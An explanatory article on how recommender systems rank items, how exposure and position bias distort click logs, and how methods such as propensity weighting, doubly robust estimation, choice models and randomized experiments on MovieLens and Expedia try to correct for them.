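# Exposure bias and other cognitive biases in recommender systems, and why satisfaction does not measure decision quality

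## How does a recommender system decide what people see?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person by predicting how that person will respond. The items may be products, films, songs, news articles, posts or other people's accounts. Amazon launched the first widely known large system in the late 1990s and Netflix followed in 2000, but most social networks adopted the technique only in the 2010s, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. A large platform now tends to run several systems at once. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a primer for policymakers and product designers, mentions separate systems for the main feed, the sidebar, suggested accounts and advertisements.

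Recommender systems exist because catalogues are too big for anyone to look through. People choosing without them use crude rules to narrow the options, such as rejecting every option that fails on one important attribute. Jameson, Willemsen and colleagues (2015), in *Human Decision Making and Recommender Systems*, argue that even a highly imperfect algorithm can often do this initial narrowing better, and they treat recommenders as tools for helping people choose well. A company funded by advertising also wants people to spend more time on its service, so that it can sell more advertisements. This aim only sometimes coincides with helping people choose well.

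### From the catalogue to a short list

Platforms keep many details private, but the general design is well known. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) describes it, drawing on company blog posts, papers by platform engineers, press investigations and leaked documents.

Software first removes items that break the platform's rules. A fast, rough step then cuts a pool of perhaps millions of items to around 500 candidates that might interest the person. On a service built around following, these are mostly new posts from the accounts the person follows. On other services a small model chooses them, often one that engineers have trained to imitate the larger model used later. The number of candidates varies widely. *Gryphon* (2026) describes a music service where more than 15 separate programs proposed 10,000 candidates for each request, and a preliminary ranker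 passed 3,000 of them to the final one. When the engineers switched to a single program that proposed only 1,000, the share of active users rose by 0.43%. The larger model never sees the items removed at this stage, including any it would have scored highly.

For each surviving candidate, a larger model predicts the person's response. It may predict the probability of a click, a like or a comment, the number of minutes the person will watch, or the star rating they would give. Netflix at first predicted ratings from one to five. The model learns to make these predictions from how similar people responded to similar items in the past. It treats two people as similar mainly when they have responded to the same items. Age, language and location help with a newcomer, but they matter less once the person has built up a history.

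The predictions are not very accurate for any one person. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay, the chance that a user engages with a recommended post is below 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. Since users don't engage with most recommendations, it is important to know what a lack of engagement means.

Next, the system combines the predictions into one score per item. In its simplest form the calculation is a weighted sum:

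score = (w₁ × chance of a like) + (w₂ × chance of a reply) + (w₃ × chance of a share) + other terms

Each w is a weight, a number that sets how much one kind of response counts. A weight can be negative, such as the weight on the chance that the person will ask to see fewer posts of this kind. The "other terms" include a penalty for news that is probably low quality. Thorburn and colleagues stress that no real platform ranks by engagement alone, meaning observable use of a service, such as clicks, replies, viewing time and return visits.

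Changing the weights can reorder a feed even when the posts, the reader and the predictions stay the same. According to its documentation, the social network X, formerly Twitter, draws posts both from accounts a person follows and from accounts they don't. It uses a single model to predict the probability of each kind of engagement, then ranks posts by a weighted combination of those probabilities. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) notes that in August 2026 the company published new weights that cut the value of a reply from 13.5 to 5.0. In a simplified example with two invented posts, a like always counts 1 and nothing else but replies matters. The first post has a 2% chance of a reply and a 10% chance of a like. The second has a 0.5% chance of a reply and a 25% chance of a like. Under the old reply weight, the first post scores 0.37 and the second about 0.32, so the first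 ranks higher. Under the new weight, they score 0.20 and about 0.28, so the second ranks higher.

The company has to decide what counts as a good recommendation. Before 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them, and misleading thumbnails spread across the site. It then switched to expected watch time, which credits a video with only one minute if the viewer leaves after a minute.

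Sorting by score alone can fill a page with nearly identical items, so a last step adjusts the order. Instagram, for example, has penalized successive posts from the same author in its Explore view. The system then shows the top few items on the screen, but users still miss many of them. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds.

Some newer designs combine these steps. At Yandex Music, a streaming service, engineers replaced more than 15 candidate generators, the preliminary ranker and the final ranker with one model, and *Gryphon-v2* (2026) reports 1.41% more active users in an online experiment. *OneTrans-V2* (2026) describes a similar design at a large shopping service, where the value of sales per user rose by 9.74%. Little changes for users, since a model still picks a few items from a huge stock. The main results in both trials measure use and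 spending, not whether people picked the right product.

Finally, the service logs what people did with the list, and engineers retrain the model on the log. In *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020) draw this process as a circle in which people produce data, a model learns from it, and the model selects what people see next. This is a feedback loop, because recommendations shape the behaviour that becomes the data for later recommendations. The log is therefore a poor substitute for an experiment, since it mostly holds responses to whatever an earlier version of the system showed, along with whatever people looked for themselves.

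### What people do and what people say

The log contains two kinds of evidence. Implicit feedback is behavior, such as clicking, watching or buying. Explicit feedback is what people say in star ratings or in answers to survey questions such as "Is this item worth your time?"

Implicit feedback is far more plentiful than explicit feedback because companies can collect it without asking users to fill in questionnaires. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay gives a rough estimate for someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years. If the average video lasts 20 seconds and the person skips half of them, the company would have records on over half a million videos for that one user.

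Behavior is also harder to interpret. People comment on posts they like and on posts that annoy them, so you can't tell from the number of comments which reaction people had. Moehring and colleagues sort signals by how deliberate they are, how much effort they take, whether the person states a preference or the platform infers one, and how clear the meaning is. Resharing a link without opening it is impulsive, while filling in a survey is deliberate. Writing a long comment is usually deliberate too, though they acknowledge that it can be an impulsive rant. The distinction between stated and inferred preferences is a little unclear. Chen and colleagues count a purchase as implicit feedback, while Moehring and colleagues list it as a stated preference but add that impulse buying makes it ambiguous.

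Another weakness of clicks and purchases is that they provide very little negative feedback. A click is some evidence of interest, but a missing click could mean that the person saw the item and passed on it, overlooked it, or never had it on their screen. A one-star rating is clearly negative, but the system gets one only if the person takes the trouble to rate the item.

### From shown to rated

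The following example is an illustration, with invented numbers. A shop sells three laptops that are alike in everything except price and battery life.

| Laptop | Price | Battery life |
|---|---|---|
| A | $600 | 8 hours |
| B | $900 | 12 hours |
| D | $950 | 11 hours |

B dominates D, which means that B is better in at least one respect and worse in none. B costs $50 less and runs an hour longer, so a shopper who cares about money and battery life has no reason to choose D. Neither A nor B dominates the other. A costs $300 less than B but runs four hours less, so the better buy depends on whether the shopper works at a desk or on trains. Jameson and colleagues use the same pattern, with three mobile internet plans, to explain how a dominated option can influence a choice.

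A shopper passes through six links on the way from the shop's catalogue to a review.

| Link | What happens | Where bias can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Shown | The shop's page displays some of the laptops | Exposure bias |
| Noticed | The shopper looks at some of those on the page | Position bias |
| Compared | The shopper weighs price against battery life | Cognitive biases, and position bias again |
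| Chosen | The shopper buys one | Cognitive biases |
| Consumed | The shopper lives with the laptop and learns what it is like | The experience covers only the laptop bought |
| Rated | The shopper gives it some stars | Cognitive biases |

Exposure bias belongs to the first link. It arises because people can respond only to items the system has shown them, so a lack of response does not mean a lack of interest. The error is in the data and in what engineers infer from them, not in the behavior of a shopper who didn't click on B because she never saw it.

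A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of human judgment from a stated standard of good reasoning or consistent choice. "Systematic" means that the errors lean one way, whereas random errors tend to cancel out over many shoppers. Preferring A to B to save money is not a bias, because it violates no such standard. But under one common standard of consistency, adding D to the page should not change anyone's preference between A and B, since D offers nothing that B lacks. Shoppers who would have bought A but switch to B when D appears have departed from that standard, even though each of them could give a reasonable explanation for buying B.

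Position bias is people's tendency to choose items placed higher in a list more often, whatever their merit. Chen and colleagues distinguish two causes. People look less often at items further down, so they never see some of the laptops on a page. They also trust the system's ordering, and so think better of the items at the top. Both effects appear in the log the same way, as clicks near the top of the list. Some of this behaviour is sensible, because a shopper who stops at the first laptop that seems good enough saves time, though they may miss a better one.

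When a shopper compares laptops, the wording of a description or an option the shop has preselected can sway the choice. Using the chosen laptop then teaches the shopper about its battery, but not about the laptops they didn't buy. To rate it later, the shopper has to turn mixed memories into a number. Jameson and colleagues doubt that a rating measures one fixed quantity of liking, because the answer depends on the question, the moment and what comes to mind.

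### Four meanings of a good result

When people say that a recommender works well, they may mean any of four things. Engagement is observable use of the service. User experience is how a person feels about the system and its interface. Choice satisfaction is how a person feels about the item they chose. Decision quality is how good the choice is by a stated standard, given the person's aims and the options that existed.

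The middle two are especially easy to confuse. Knijnenburg et al.'s framework for evaluating recommenders divides user experience into process, system and outcome, and counts choice satisfaction as part of the outcome. In *Easy to Please*, Schaffer, O'Donovan and Höllerer (2018) separate choice satisfaction from user experience, because a person can get frustrated with a website and still find an excellent film. They also worry that a sleek interface may put people in a good mood, which may then raise their ratings of the choice. Researchers who read those ratings as evidence of good decisions would be mistaking the effect of the interface for the quality of the choice.

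In the laptop example, a purchase can score well on engagement, user experience and choice satisfaction and still be a poor decision. Suppose the shop's page displays A and D but leaves out B. The shopper travels a lot, wants a long battery life, finds the page pleasant to use and buys D within five minutes. The battery lasts as advertised, and the shopper gives D five stars. Choosing D over A was sensible, since neither dominates the other. But B was also in stock, $50 cheaper than D and with an extra hour of battery, so the decision was poor measured against everything the shop sold. The log now contains a sale and five stars for D and nothing for B, and a model trained on that log will tend to move D further up the page.

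## What is exposure bias, and how far can it be corrected?

Shoppers did not click on Laptop B because the shop's page did not show it. Engineers who have only a log of clicks cannot distinguish this from a lack of interest. Chen and colleagues call this problem exposure bias.

Chen and colleagues trace exposure bias to several influences on what a person sees. An earlier version of the system chose much of it, which is why some researchers use the term "previous model bias". People also search for items themselves, so they see more of what they already like. Friends, communities and location expose them to other items, and popular items are easier to find than obscure ones. Chen and colleagues list position bias separately because only part of it comes from what people see.

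Exposure bias can also mean the unequal representation of items and suppliers in the results, as in *Mitigating Exposure Bias in Online Learning to Rank Recommendation* (2024). This is a question of fairness to sellers. The mere-exposure effect, a separate concept from psychology, is people's tendency to like something more after they have encountered it repeatedly.

Statisticians call data like these missing not at random, meaning that the chance a response is missing is related to what it would have been. Ratings have the same problem, because people choose what to rate. The survey by Chen and colleagues describes a study in which Marlin and colleagues asked people to rate randomly selected items, then compared these ratings with ratings of items people had picked themselves. People tended to pick items they liked, and they were more likely to rate items that were particularly good or bad.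 The average of volunteered ratings is therefore a poor measure of what people think of the whole catalogue.

### What a click count contains

One equation sums up the problem:

P(click) = P(shown) × P(click if shown)

P(shown) is the propensity, the probability that the service shows a given item to a given person. P(click if shown) is the probability that the person clicks on the item if it is shown, which is the item's appeal. Engineers want to know the appeal, but click counts also depend on the propensity.

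In a list, the first term depends on rank:

P(click at rank k) = P(looks at rank k) × P(click if looked at)

If 60% of users look at the first item and 15% look at the tenth, an item that appeals to 20% of those who look will get clicks from 12% of users in first place and 3% in tenth. This assumes that rank doesn't affect people's opinion of an item once they look at it. But people also trust the system's ordering, so the share of lookers who click is probably higher near the top. Chen and colleagues note that the usual corrections for position ignore this trust.

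The following example uses invented numbers. A film service has 1,000 users and two documentaries, one about whales and one about bridges. Each appeals to 20% of the people who see it. The home page has room for one film, and the service shows the whale film to 900 users and the bridge film to the other 100.

| | Whale film | Bridge film |
|---|---|---|
| Users who see it | 900 | 100 |
| Clicks | 180 | 20 |
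| Clicks as a share of all users | 18% | 2% |
| Clicks as a share of those who saw it | 20% | 20% |
| Users who didn't click | 820 | 980 |
| Of these, users who never saw it | 100 | 900 |

A model that ranks by clicks puts the whale film ahead of the bridge film by nine to one, although users like the two equally. About 92% of the people who didn't click on the bridge film never had the chance to.

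A common fix treats a missing click as only weak evidence of dislike. If each one counts as a tenth of a dislike, the whale film has 180 clicks against 82 dislikes, a score of 69%, and the bridge film has 20 clicks against 98 dislikes, a score of 17%. The gap has narrowed, but the ranking is still wrong, because a missing click means something different for each film. Chen and colleagues call such methods simple but coarse.

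### How a small lead grows

The service now retrains its model every week and divides the place on the home page among the films according to the previous week's clicks. If each film's share is proportional to its clicks, the bridge film's share stays at 10% indefinitely, so retraining neither increases the error nor corrects it.

Real systems usually favor the leaders more strongly than this, because they have few places and give them to the items with the highest scores. A simple model of this makes each film's share of views proportional to the square of its clicks. The whale film then gets 81 views for each view of the bridge film, so in the second week 988 users see the whale film and 12 see the bridge film. By the third week, fewer than one user in 1,000 sees the bridge film.

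The early lead can come from luck. If the service starts by showing each film to 500 users, each should get about 100 clicks, but 105 for the whale film and 95 for the bridge film would be ordinary. Under the squared rule, with no further luck, the whale film's audience grows over the next five retrainings to 550, 599, 690, 832 and 961 users out of 1,000, even though its appeal stays at 20%.

*On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems* (Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach, 2026) simulated this kind of loop with real algorithms. The researchers used four public datasets covering films, music and shopping, and eight recommendation algorithms ranging from simple ones to neural networks. In each of 50 rounds, they retrained the algorithm and gave every simulated user a list of 30 items. The user picked one at random and gave it a rating close to four stars.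 The new ratings were then added to the training data.

The recommended items gained popularity faster than the growth of the data could explain. In Epinions, one of the shopping datasets, 8,485 users each added one rating per round. Random recommendations would have spread these ratings over 8,462 items, or about one per item each round, but the popularity of the recommended items rose markedly faster. Over time, nearly every algorithm also concentrated its recommendations on fewer items, though one neural model did not on the smallest dataset.

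The simulated users chose at random, regardless of an item's popularity or position, so the concentration must have come from what the lists contained. Holzleitner and colleagues acknowledge that the random choices make it hard to say how strong the effect would be on a real service, where people reject poor suggestions and look for things themselves. They also expected accuracy scores to rise in general as the data grew. By the later rounds, the data included many random picks from the algorithms' own lists, so an algorithm could raise its score partly by predicting which items earlier lists had offered.

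A service can counter the loop by reordering its lists to include less popular items. Holzleitner and colleagues tried two such methods. On the larger film dataset, the benefits lasted through all 50 rounds, although the methods needed strong settings to have a notable effect. On Epinions, the benefits were sometimes small. Even with reordering, engineers still need a way to estimate the appeal of an item that few people have seen.

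### Taking account of the other options

The simplest correction is to log every display as well as every click, and divide clicks by displays. That gives 180/900 and 20/100, or 20% for both films. Many datasets record only clicks, which rules this out. The click rate also depends on what else is displayed, since a film will get more clicks next to two dull films than next to two excellent ones.

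Discrete choice models, which economists use to study purchases, deal with both problems by treating each click as a choice from a particular set of options. Each option has a utility V for the person, plus a random part that covers whatever the analyst can't observe. The person picks the option with the highest total. In the most common version, the multinomial logit model, the probabilities are:

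P(choose j from set C) = exp(Vⱼ) / (sum of exp(V) over every option in C)

Options outside the set don't enter the formula, so an item isn't penalized when the service doesn't show it. The formula also accounts for the other options shown. If two options have utilities of 3 and 1, the first gets 88.1% of the choices. When a third option with a utility of 2 is added, the first option's share drops to 66.5%, even though people like it as much as before. Judged by click rate alone, the first option would seem to have become less appealing.

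Krause, Deriyeva and colleagues (2024), in *The Relevance of Item-Co-Exposure For Exposure Bias Mitigation*, tested these models on human choices. Each participant in an online study made 40 choices, each from a set of four educational courses. The 100 courses formed two groups of 50, and in some of the choices from the second group, five courses were more likely to appear. The researchers built pairs of datasets that differed only in how they exposed these five courses. They trained models on both datasets in each pair and compared the rankings for a separate set of users. The training data included none of those users' choices from the second group, so any difference in the rankings came from what other people had been shown.

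Giving the five courses 3.2 times the exposure led ordinary models to rank them up to 17 places too high out of 50. The choice models made almost no error. Most existing correction methods did little, though two reduced the error by about a third. Another had very little bias, but its recommendations were close to random, possibly because the dataset's unusual structure interfered with it.

The researchers also varied the competition by placing the five courses next to popular or unpopular rivals. This shifted the courses' rank by 8 to 10 places in the ordinary models. A simple choice model that treated each displayed course separately had handled extra exposure well, but it was biased here. Only the models that evaluated all four options together avoided this bias. A service therefore needs to log which items appeared together, as well as how often each one appeared. The figure of 17 places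 can't be applied to a real service, because Krause and colleagues chose the factor of 3.2 arbitrarily. They note that gaps in exposure on real services can be much larger.

Choice models assume a pattern in how people choose, and an engineer who assumes the wrong pattern will misjudge what people like. In the multinomial logit model, the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options stays the same whatever else is available. With utilities of 3 and 1, it is about 7.4 to 1, with or without a third option. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (Krause and Oosterhuis, 2025) compares this with another model that gives the same probabilities when only those two options are available. When a third is added, the probability of choosing the weaker of the original two falls to 5.3% in that model and 9.0% in the logit model.

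Krause and Oosterhuis built a model that learns the pattern from the data along with people's preferences. On synthetic data it worked reliably whichever pattern they had used to generate the choices, while the older models were accurate only when their assumptions matched that pattern. But in all models of this type, including this one, adding an option can make the existing options less likely to be chosen, never more likely. If adding laptop D to the page makes shoppers switch from A to B, none of these models can represent the switch, and an engineer may conclude that people like B more than they do.

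### Weighting clicks by propensity

Another correction follows from the first equation. If the probability of a click is the propensity times the appeal, dividing it by the propensity leaves the appeal. Inverse propensity weighting, also called inverse propensity scoring, applies this to individual clicks by counting each one as 1 divided by the probability that the service would show that item to that person.

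The derivation is short. For one item and one person, let r be 1 if the person would click on seeing the item and 0 otherwise. Let s be 1 if the service shows the item and 0 if it doesn't, and let p be the propensity, the probability that s is 1. With N users, the estimate of the item's appeal is:

estimate = (1/N) × (sum over all users of s × r / p)

Since s is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, its average value is p. The average value of s × r / p is therefore p × r / p, which is r. Adding these averages over all users and dividing by N gives the share of users who would click if the service showed everyone the item.

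Each click on the whale film counts as 1/0.9, or about 1.11, so 180 clicks become 200. Each click on the bridge film counts as 1/0.1, or 10, so 20 clicks become 200. Both totals equal 20% of the 1,000 users.

Dividing clicks by views gave the same answer because the service in this example assigned the films at random. The weights matter when a service chooses who sees a film. Suppose the bridge film appeals to 30% of the 500 users who are engineers and 10% of the other 500, which is still 20% overall. The service shows it to 90 engineers and 10 others, and gets 27 clicks from the engineers and one from the others. The click rate is 28%, which overstates the film's overall appeal. The propensities are 0.18 for engineers and 0.02 for the rest. Dividing each group's clicks by its propensity gives 150 for the engineers and 50 for the others, or 200 out of 1,000, which is again 20%.

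The weighted estimates are right on average, but they are not equally reliable. In the original example, where everyone has the same propensity p for a film whose true appeal is a, the standard error is:

standard error = √((a/p − a²) / N)

The standard error is about 0.013 for the whale film and 0.044 for the bridge film. If the service repeated the exercise many times, the whale film's estimate would usually fall between 17% and 23%, and the bridge film's between 11% and 29%. Most of the bridge film's extra error comes from its small audience rather than the weights, since an unweighted click rate from 100 views has a standard error of 0.040.

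The method becomes unreliable at very low propensities. If the service shows a film to only one user in 1,000, a click from that user counts 1,000 times, and the estimated appeal is either 0% or 100%. Engineers often cap the weights to prevent this. A cap of 5 would make the bridge film's estimate more stable but would also lower it to 10%, half the true figure.

### Combining weights with predictions

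Doubly robust estimation reduces the dependence on weights by starting from a model's predictions. The model predicts a click probability m for every user, including those who never saw the item. The people who did see it then supply a correction:

estimate = (1/N) × (sum over all users of m + s × (r − m) / p)

Suppose a model predicts that each user has a 15% chance of clicking on the bridge film if shown it. For the 100 people who saw it, the model predicts 15 clicks, but there were 20. Each of the five extra clicks counts ten times, which adds 50 clicks per 1,000 users, or five percentage points. Adding these to the prediction gives 20%.

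Chen, Dong and colleagues (2021) explain in *AutoDebias* that the doubly robust estimate stays unbiased if either the predictions or the propensities are accurate. If engineers wrongly believe that the bridge film's propensity is 0.2, weighting alone gives 10%, but the doubly robust estimate still gives 20% if the model predicted 20%. If both the prediction and the propensity are wrong, the estimate may be wrong too. For example, a prediction of 15% and a propensity of 0.2 give 17.5%.

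### Unseen items and unknown propensities

A third film, about knots, has never been shown to anyone on the service. Its propensity is zero, and it has no clicks to weight. In *AutoDebias*, Chen and colleagues note that this is common because systems tend to display popular items, leaving many unpopular ones with little chance of appearing. Engineers have to supply guessed responses for these items. A model trained only on the visible part of the catalogue will perform worse if the rest follows a different pattern. Chen and colleagues' method uses a small sample of randomly displayed items to set both the weights and the guesses.

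On a large platform, many of these gaps come from the candidate generator, the program that cuts millions of items down to a few hundred. Chapagain (2026), in *CASP*, considers a team that wants to replace its generator with one that surfaces rarer items, about which the old log contains little evidence. Chapagain proves that judging each generator on its own, without considering what the ranker could do with its candidates, can lead to an arbitrarily bad choice.

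The proposed alternative estimates the value of each whole system with a doubly robust method, then subtracts a penalty. The penalty grows with the average squared weight, which in the film example is about 1.1 for the whale film and 10 for the bridge film. This lowers the score of a system that looks good only because of a few heavily weighted clicks. That system may still have been the best one, so the team gives up some expected value in return for better evidence.

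Engineers may not know the propensities. In Meta's advertising systems, steps such as auctions, audience targeting and caching come after the ranking model, and the company doesn't log the resulting probabilities. To work around this, Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IPS*, trained a classifier to tell whether a displayed advertisement came from the current system or from one of several proposed replacements, and used its output to estimate the weights.

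To check the results, they used five proposed systems whose real click rates they knew, because Meta had already run them in an A/B test, where different versions serve separate shares of live traffic. Inverse propensity weighting identified the best system 24% of the time, compared with 20% for picking one at random. A method that used only predictions, from a model they had trained to suit the proposed systems, reached 40%. Adding a doubly robust correction to that model did best.

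Weighting did poorly even though its estimates of the click rates were off by only about 4%, compared with 12% to 14% for the purely predictive methods. A method can still rank systems correctly if it misjudges them all by a similar amount. The systems were also nearly tied, and the order of the top two flipped in 24 of 50 random subsamples, so these results are weak evidence about easier comparisons. In a simulation where the log had little in common with what the proposed systems would show, weighting chose correctly 60% of the time, and the best doubly robust method did so 90% of the time.

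Malmir and colleagues also derived a limit on the error of the predictive method. Some parts of this limit shrink as the log grows, but the part that comes from items with no support in the log does not. They recommend a live test for any system that would often show such items.

### Checking against random displays

A more direct approach is to show people some items at random and see what they do. The short-video app Kuaishou did this for its public dataset KuaiRand, sometimes replacing one video in a user's list with a random one from a pool of 7,583. *When Category Means Move* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared these insertions with the normal feed, using the same 12,472 users and the same 5,486 videos in both. On average, people watched about 34% of a video's length when it appeared in the normal feed and 13% when it was inserted at random.

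Most of the gap arose because people watched the same video for longer when the normal system had chosen its audience. Some of that difference is what a recommender should achieve, since a fishing video ought to do better among people who fish. The 34% is a reasonable estimate of how long the app's chosen viewers watch, but it greatly overstates how long a random user would. The insertions may also have differed in position, timing and context, so the choice of audience may not explain the whole gap.

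Companies often use such averages to decide which categories of content to promote. The ranking of the 38 categories by viewing time was fairly similar in both logs, with a correlation of 0.78, where 1 would mean an identical order. Seven of the top ten were the same. The correlation for the ranking by clicks was only 0.44, so a company that promotes categories by their click rates could make quite different choices depending on which log it used.

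Simple corrections improved the overall level more than the order of the categories. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for each user's usual viewing and set the overall average to match the random insertions. This cut the average error by 80%, but it cut the error in how categories compared with one another by only 21% and didn't reliably improve their order. They got better results when they measured each category's gap during nine days of random insertions and used it to correct the following eight days. The average error fell from 0.185 to 0.025, compared with 0.053 when they applied a single correction to every category. A service that keeps showing a small number of random items can therefore correct later averages quite well, at least over a week or so.

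Zhang and colleagues also simulated logs for which they knew every propensity exactly. Even exact propensities don't make up for a shortage of relevant views. When the log covered the target population poorly, the exact weights left an average error of 0.052 in comparisons between categories, while the cruder adjustment for each user's habits left 0.021. The weights were so uneven that the log's effective sample size was only about 5% of its actual size. With five times as many views per user, the error from the exact weights roughly halved.

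Random displays have a drawback, as the drop from 34% to 13% suggests. Chen and colleagues list harm to the user experience and profit as the main weakness of collecting such data, and companies usually keep the samples small.

Another option is to change what the model learns from the ordinary log. At Spotify, a playlist model learns from tracks that an earlier system selected, but then has to score a much broader set of candidates. It may therefore learn misleading correlations. For example, if the earlier system gave tracks with some irrelevant feature mostly to keen listeners, the model may predict more listening for any track with that feature. *Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation* (Felekis, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2026) discouraged this by penalizing the model when its internal description of a track contained information about the listener.

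The first test of the method used user and video features from KuaiRand, with invented clicks and an invented shortcut. The score is the probability that a model ranks a clicked item above an unclicked one, so random guessing scores 0.5. When the shortcut stopped working, the ordinary model's score fell from 0.725 to 0.691, while the new model's stayed at about 0.72. Exact propensity weights also prevented the drop, but the score was only 0.708, again because a few large weights dominated.

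In tests on Spotify's existing logs, the new playlist model performed about as well as the old one, but in an A/B test with millions of users, it raised streams by 0.75% and cut skips by 0.61%. The old system had shaped the logs, and the tests on them did not show this difference. The theory behind the method requires that the data include everything about listeners that affected what the old system played. Felekis and colleagues say this is almost certainly untrue at Spotify, so the A/B test is better evidence for the method than the theory is.

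### What a perfect correction would recover

A service that solved all of these problems would log every display, know every propensity, and have shown each item to plenty of people of every kind. It could then accurately estimate what share of its users would click on any item, buy it or watch it to the end. But these would still be responses to the item as the service presented it. YouTube's misleading thumbnails did well because people clicked on them, so a perfect correction for exposure would have accurately estimated a high click rate for those videos.

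In the laptop shop, correcting for exposure bias would stop B from ranking low because of poor sales when few shoppers had been shown it. But if the shop preselects D on a page that shows all three laptops, many shoppers may buy D because it is already selected. The shop could then measure accurately, with no exposure bias, how often people buy D when they see it, and rank D first. The shoppers who bought D would still have been better off with B.

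## How much does being shown or recommended change what people choose?

Services mostly recommend things that people were fairly likely to choose anyway. If users watch 5% of the films a service recommends and 1% of the rest, part of the gap exists because the service picked well. To measure the effect of the recommendation itself, researchers have to randomize which items people see or where they see them.

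### Films on MovieLens

*The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) describes a six-month experiment on MovieLens, a free, noncommercial website that recommends films but doesn't stream them. The experiment separated the effect of showing users a film from the effect of telling them it is probably a good match. MovieLens users rate films they have watched elsewhere, and the home page opens with a row of eight "top picks", each with a poster and the rating the system expects the user to give.

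For each user, the researchers took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and divided them into sets of three with nearly equal predictions. They randomly assigned one film from each set to each of three groups: control, exposure-only and recommendation. The system drew its top picks only from the recommendation group. Every user had 250 films in each group, so differences between users or in how well the films suited them can't explain a difference between the groups.

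The researchers used a survey to show people films without recommending them. When users visited the site, they saw only the titles and posters of ten films from the exposure-only and recommendation groups. They marked the films they hadn't seen, gave the rating they expected to give each one, and said how sure they were. Economists call these expectations "beliefs". Answering made users think about a film without learning what the system predicted.

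The main analysis covers 1,006 users. The researchers couldn't observe viewing directly, so they used two measures. The looser one counts any new rating as a viewing. The stricter one requires evidence that the user watched the film during the study, such as an approximate date.

| Group | Films watched, stricter measure | Films watched, looser measure |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Exposure only | 1.4% | 2.3% |
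| Recommendation | 3.2% | 3.6% |

A recommended film was therefore about three times as likely to be watched as a similar film in the control group, although users watched fewer than 4% of recommended films. The table covers films that appeared in the survey or the top picks, plus the others in their sets of three. The effects were smaller across all 750 films, partly because many films in the recommendation group never appeared on the home page.

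The relative size of the exposure and recommendation effects depends on the measure. By the stricter measure, exposure added 0.2 percentage points and recommendation added another 1.8, or 90% of the total. By the looser measure, they added 1.1 and 1.3 points, and recommendation's share falls to 54%. The stricter measure is probably the better guide. The survey asked users to rate any listed film they had already seen, so the looser measure can count films they watched years ago. Control films never appeared in the survey, so it could not raise their counts in the same way.

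The extra effect of recommendation may come partly from additional exposure. A recommended film appeared at the top of the home page, possibly on several visits, and users could click through to its trailer and synopsis. In the survey, users saw a title and a poster with no link. The comparison therefore measures what a place among the top picks adds to a mention in a survey, which differs slightly from the effect of information alone.

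Users' beliefs about films help test whether recommendations affected viewing by giving them information. Among films the system hadn't recommended, users were about one percentage point more likely to watch a film for each extra star they expected to give it. They were two to three points less likely to watch it if they were completely uncertain rather than completely certain. On average, recommending a film changed neither users' uncertainty nor the distance between their expected rating and the system's prediction, but it did change both when users started out very unsure. At the highest level of uncertainty, the estimates imply that a recommendation brought the expected rating about 0.05 stars closer to the prediction and cut uncertainty by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

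These shifts are very small. If beliefs affected viewing as strongly as the figures above suggest, the measured shifts would add only about a tenth of a percentage point to viewing, a small part of the 1.8 points that recommendation added. Aridor and colleagues point out that their test is conservative, because the later survey covered only unseen films and so left out anyone whom a recommendation had persuaded to watch.

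Recommending a film also raised the chance that a user would open its details page for more information by 4.5 percentage points, from a baseline of 1.2%. Exposure alone had no effect. Users who opened the page ended up less uncertain and closer to the system's prediction, but this comparison isn't randomized because they chose to open it.

A later version of the study, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), also concludes that information matters more than exposure, particularly for less experienced consumers. Both versions describe regular users of a film site. Only about a third of those invited to the experiment enrolled, and participants had to have rated more than 100 films and been active recently, so a newcomer to a shop may respond quite differently.

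The design also can't show how much recommendations increased viewing overall. If someone has time for one film a week, watching a recommended film means not watching another, perhaps one from the control group. The difference between the groups then includes both the views that recommended films gained and the views that control films lost, so it overstates the extra viewing the recommendations produced.

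### Hotels in random order

On the travel booking site Expedia, every hotel on the page is visible in principle, but some are near the top and others are far down. *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2016) uses data from an experiment in which some travelers saw hotels in Expedia's usual order and others saw them in random order. The data cover 166,036 searches between November 2012 and June 2013, about a third of them in random order. A typical search returned around 30 hotels on the first page, with prices, star ratings and review scores. Travelers could click on a hotel for photographs and reviews before deciding whether to book.

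With a random order, a hotel's quality has nothing to do with its place in the list. Travelers nevertheless clicked much more often near the top. On average, people clicked on about 4.4% of the hotels displayed. After adjusting for price, quality and destination, the click rates compared with places 21 and below were:

| Place in the list | Extra clicks per 100 displays |
|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 6.2 |
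| 6 to 10 | 2.7 |
| 11 to 15 | 1.4 |
| 16 to 20 | 0.8 |

Once someone had clicked on a hotel, its position made no detectable difference to whether they booked it. Under the random order, about 6.7% of clicks led to a booking. The estimated effect of position on that rate was close to zero, and a difference of 20 places probably changed it by no more than about half a percentage point. Hotels near the top still got more bookings overall because more people opened their pages, which in the click equations means that position changed the chance that people looked.

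When Expedia's algorithm ranked the hotels, those near the top got more clicks and more bookings per click. Much of this advantage presumably arose because the algorithm placed suitable hotels there. An analyst with only those records would overestimate how much position itself affects choices.

Position bias can come from the effort of looking further down a list or from trust in its order. Ursu told the two apart using Expedia's results pages, which often reserved places 5, 11, 17 and 23 for discounted offers from unnamed hotels. When such an offer took fifth place, the algorithm's fifth choice moved down to sixth, although it was still the fifth named hotel. People clicked on that hotel less than when there was no offer, which points to the effort of looking further. However, the offer could also have drawn attention away from the hotel below it.

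The published version, *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2018), uses a model of how people search and estimates the average effect of one position at $1.92, down from $2.64 in the 2016 version. Both are lower than earlier estimates from data without random ordering.

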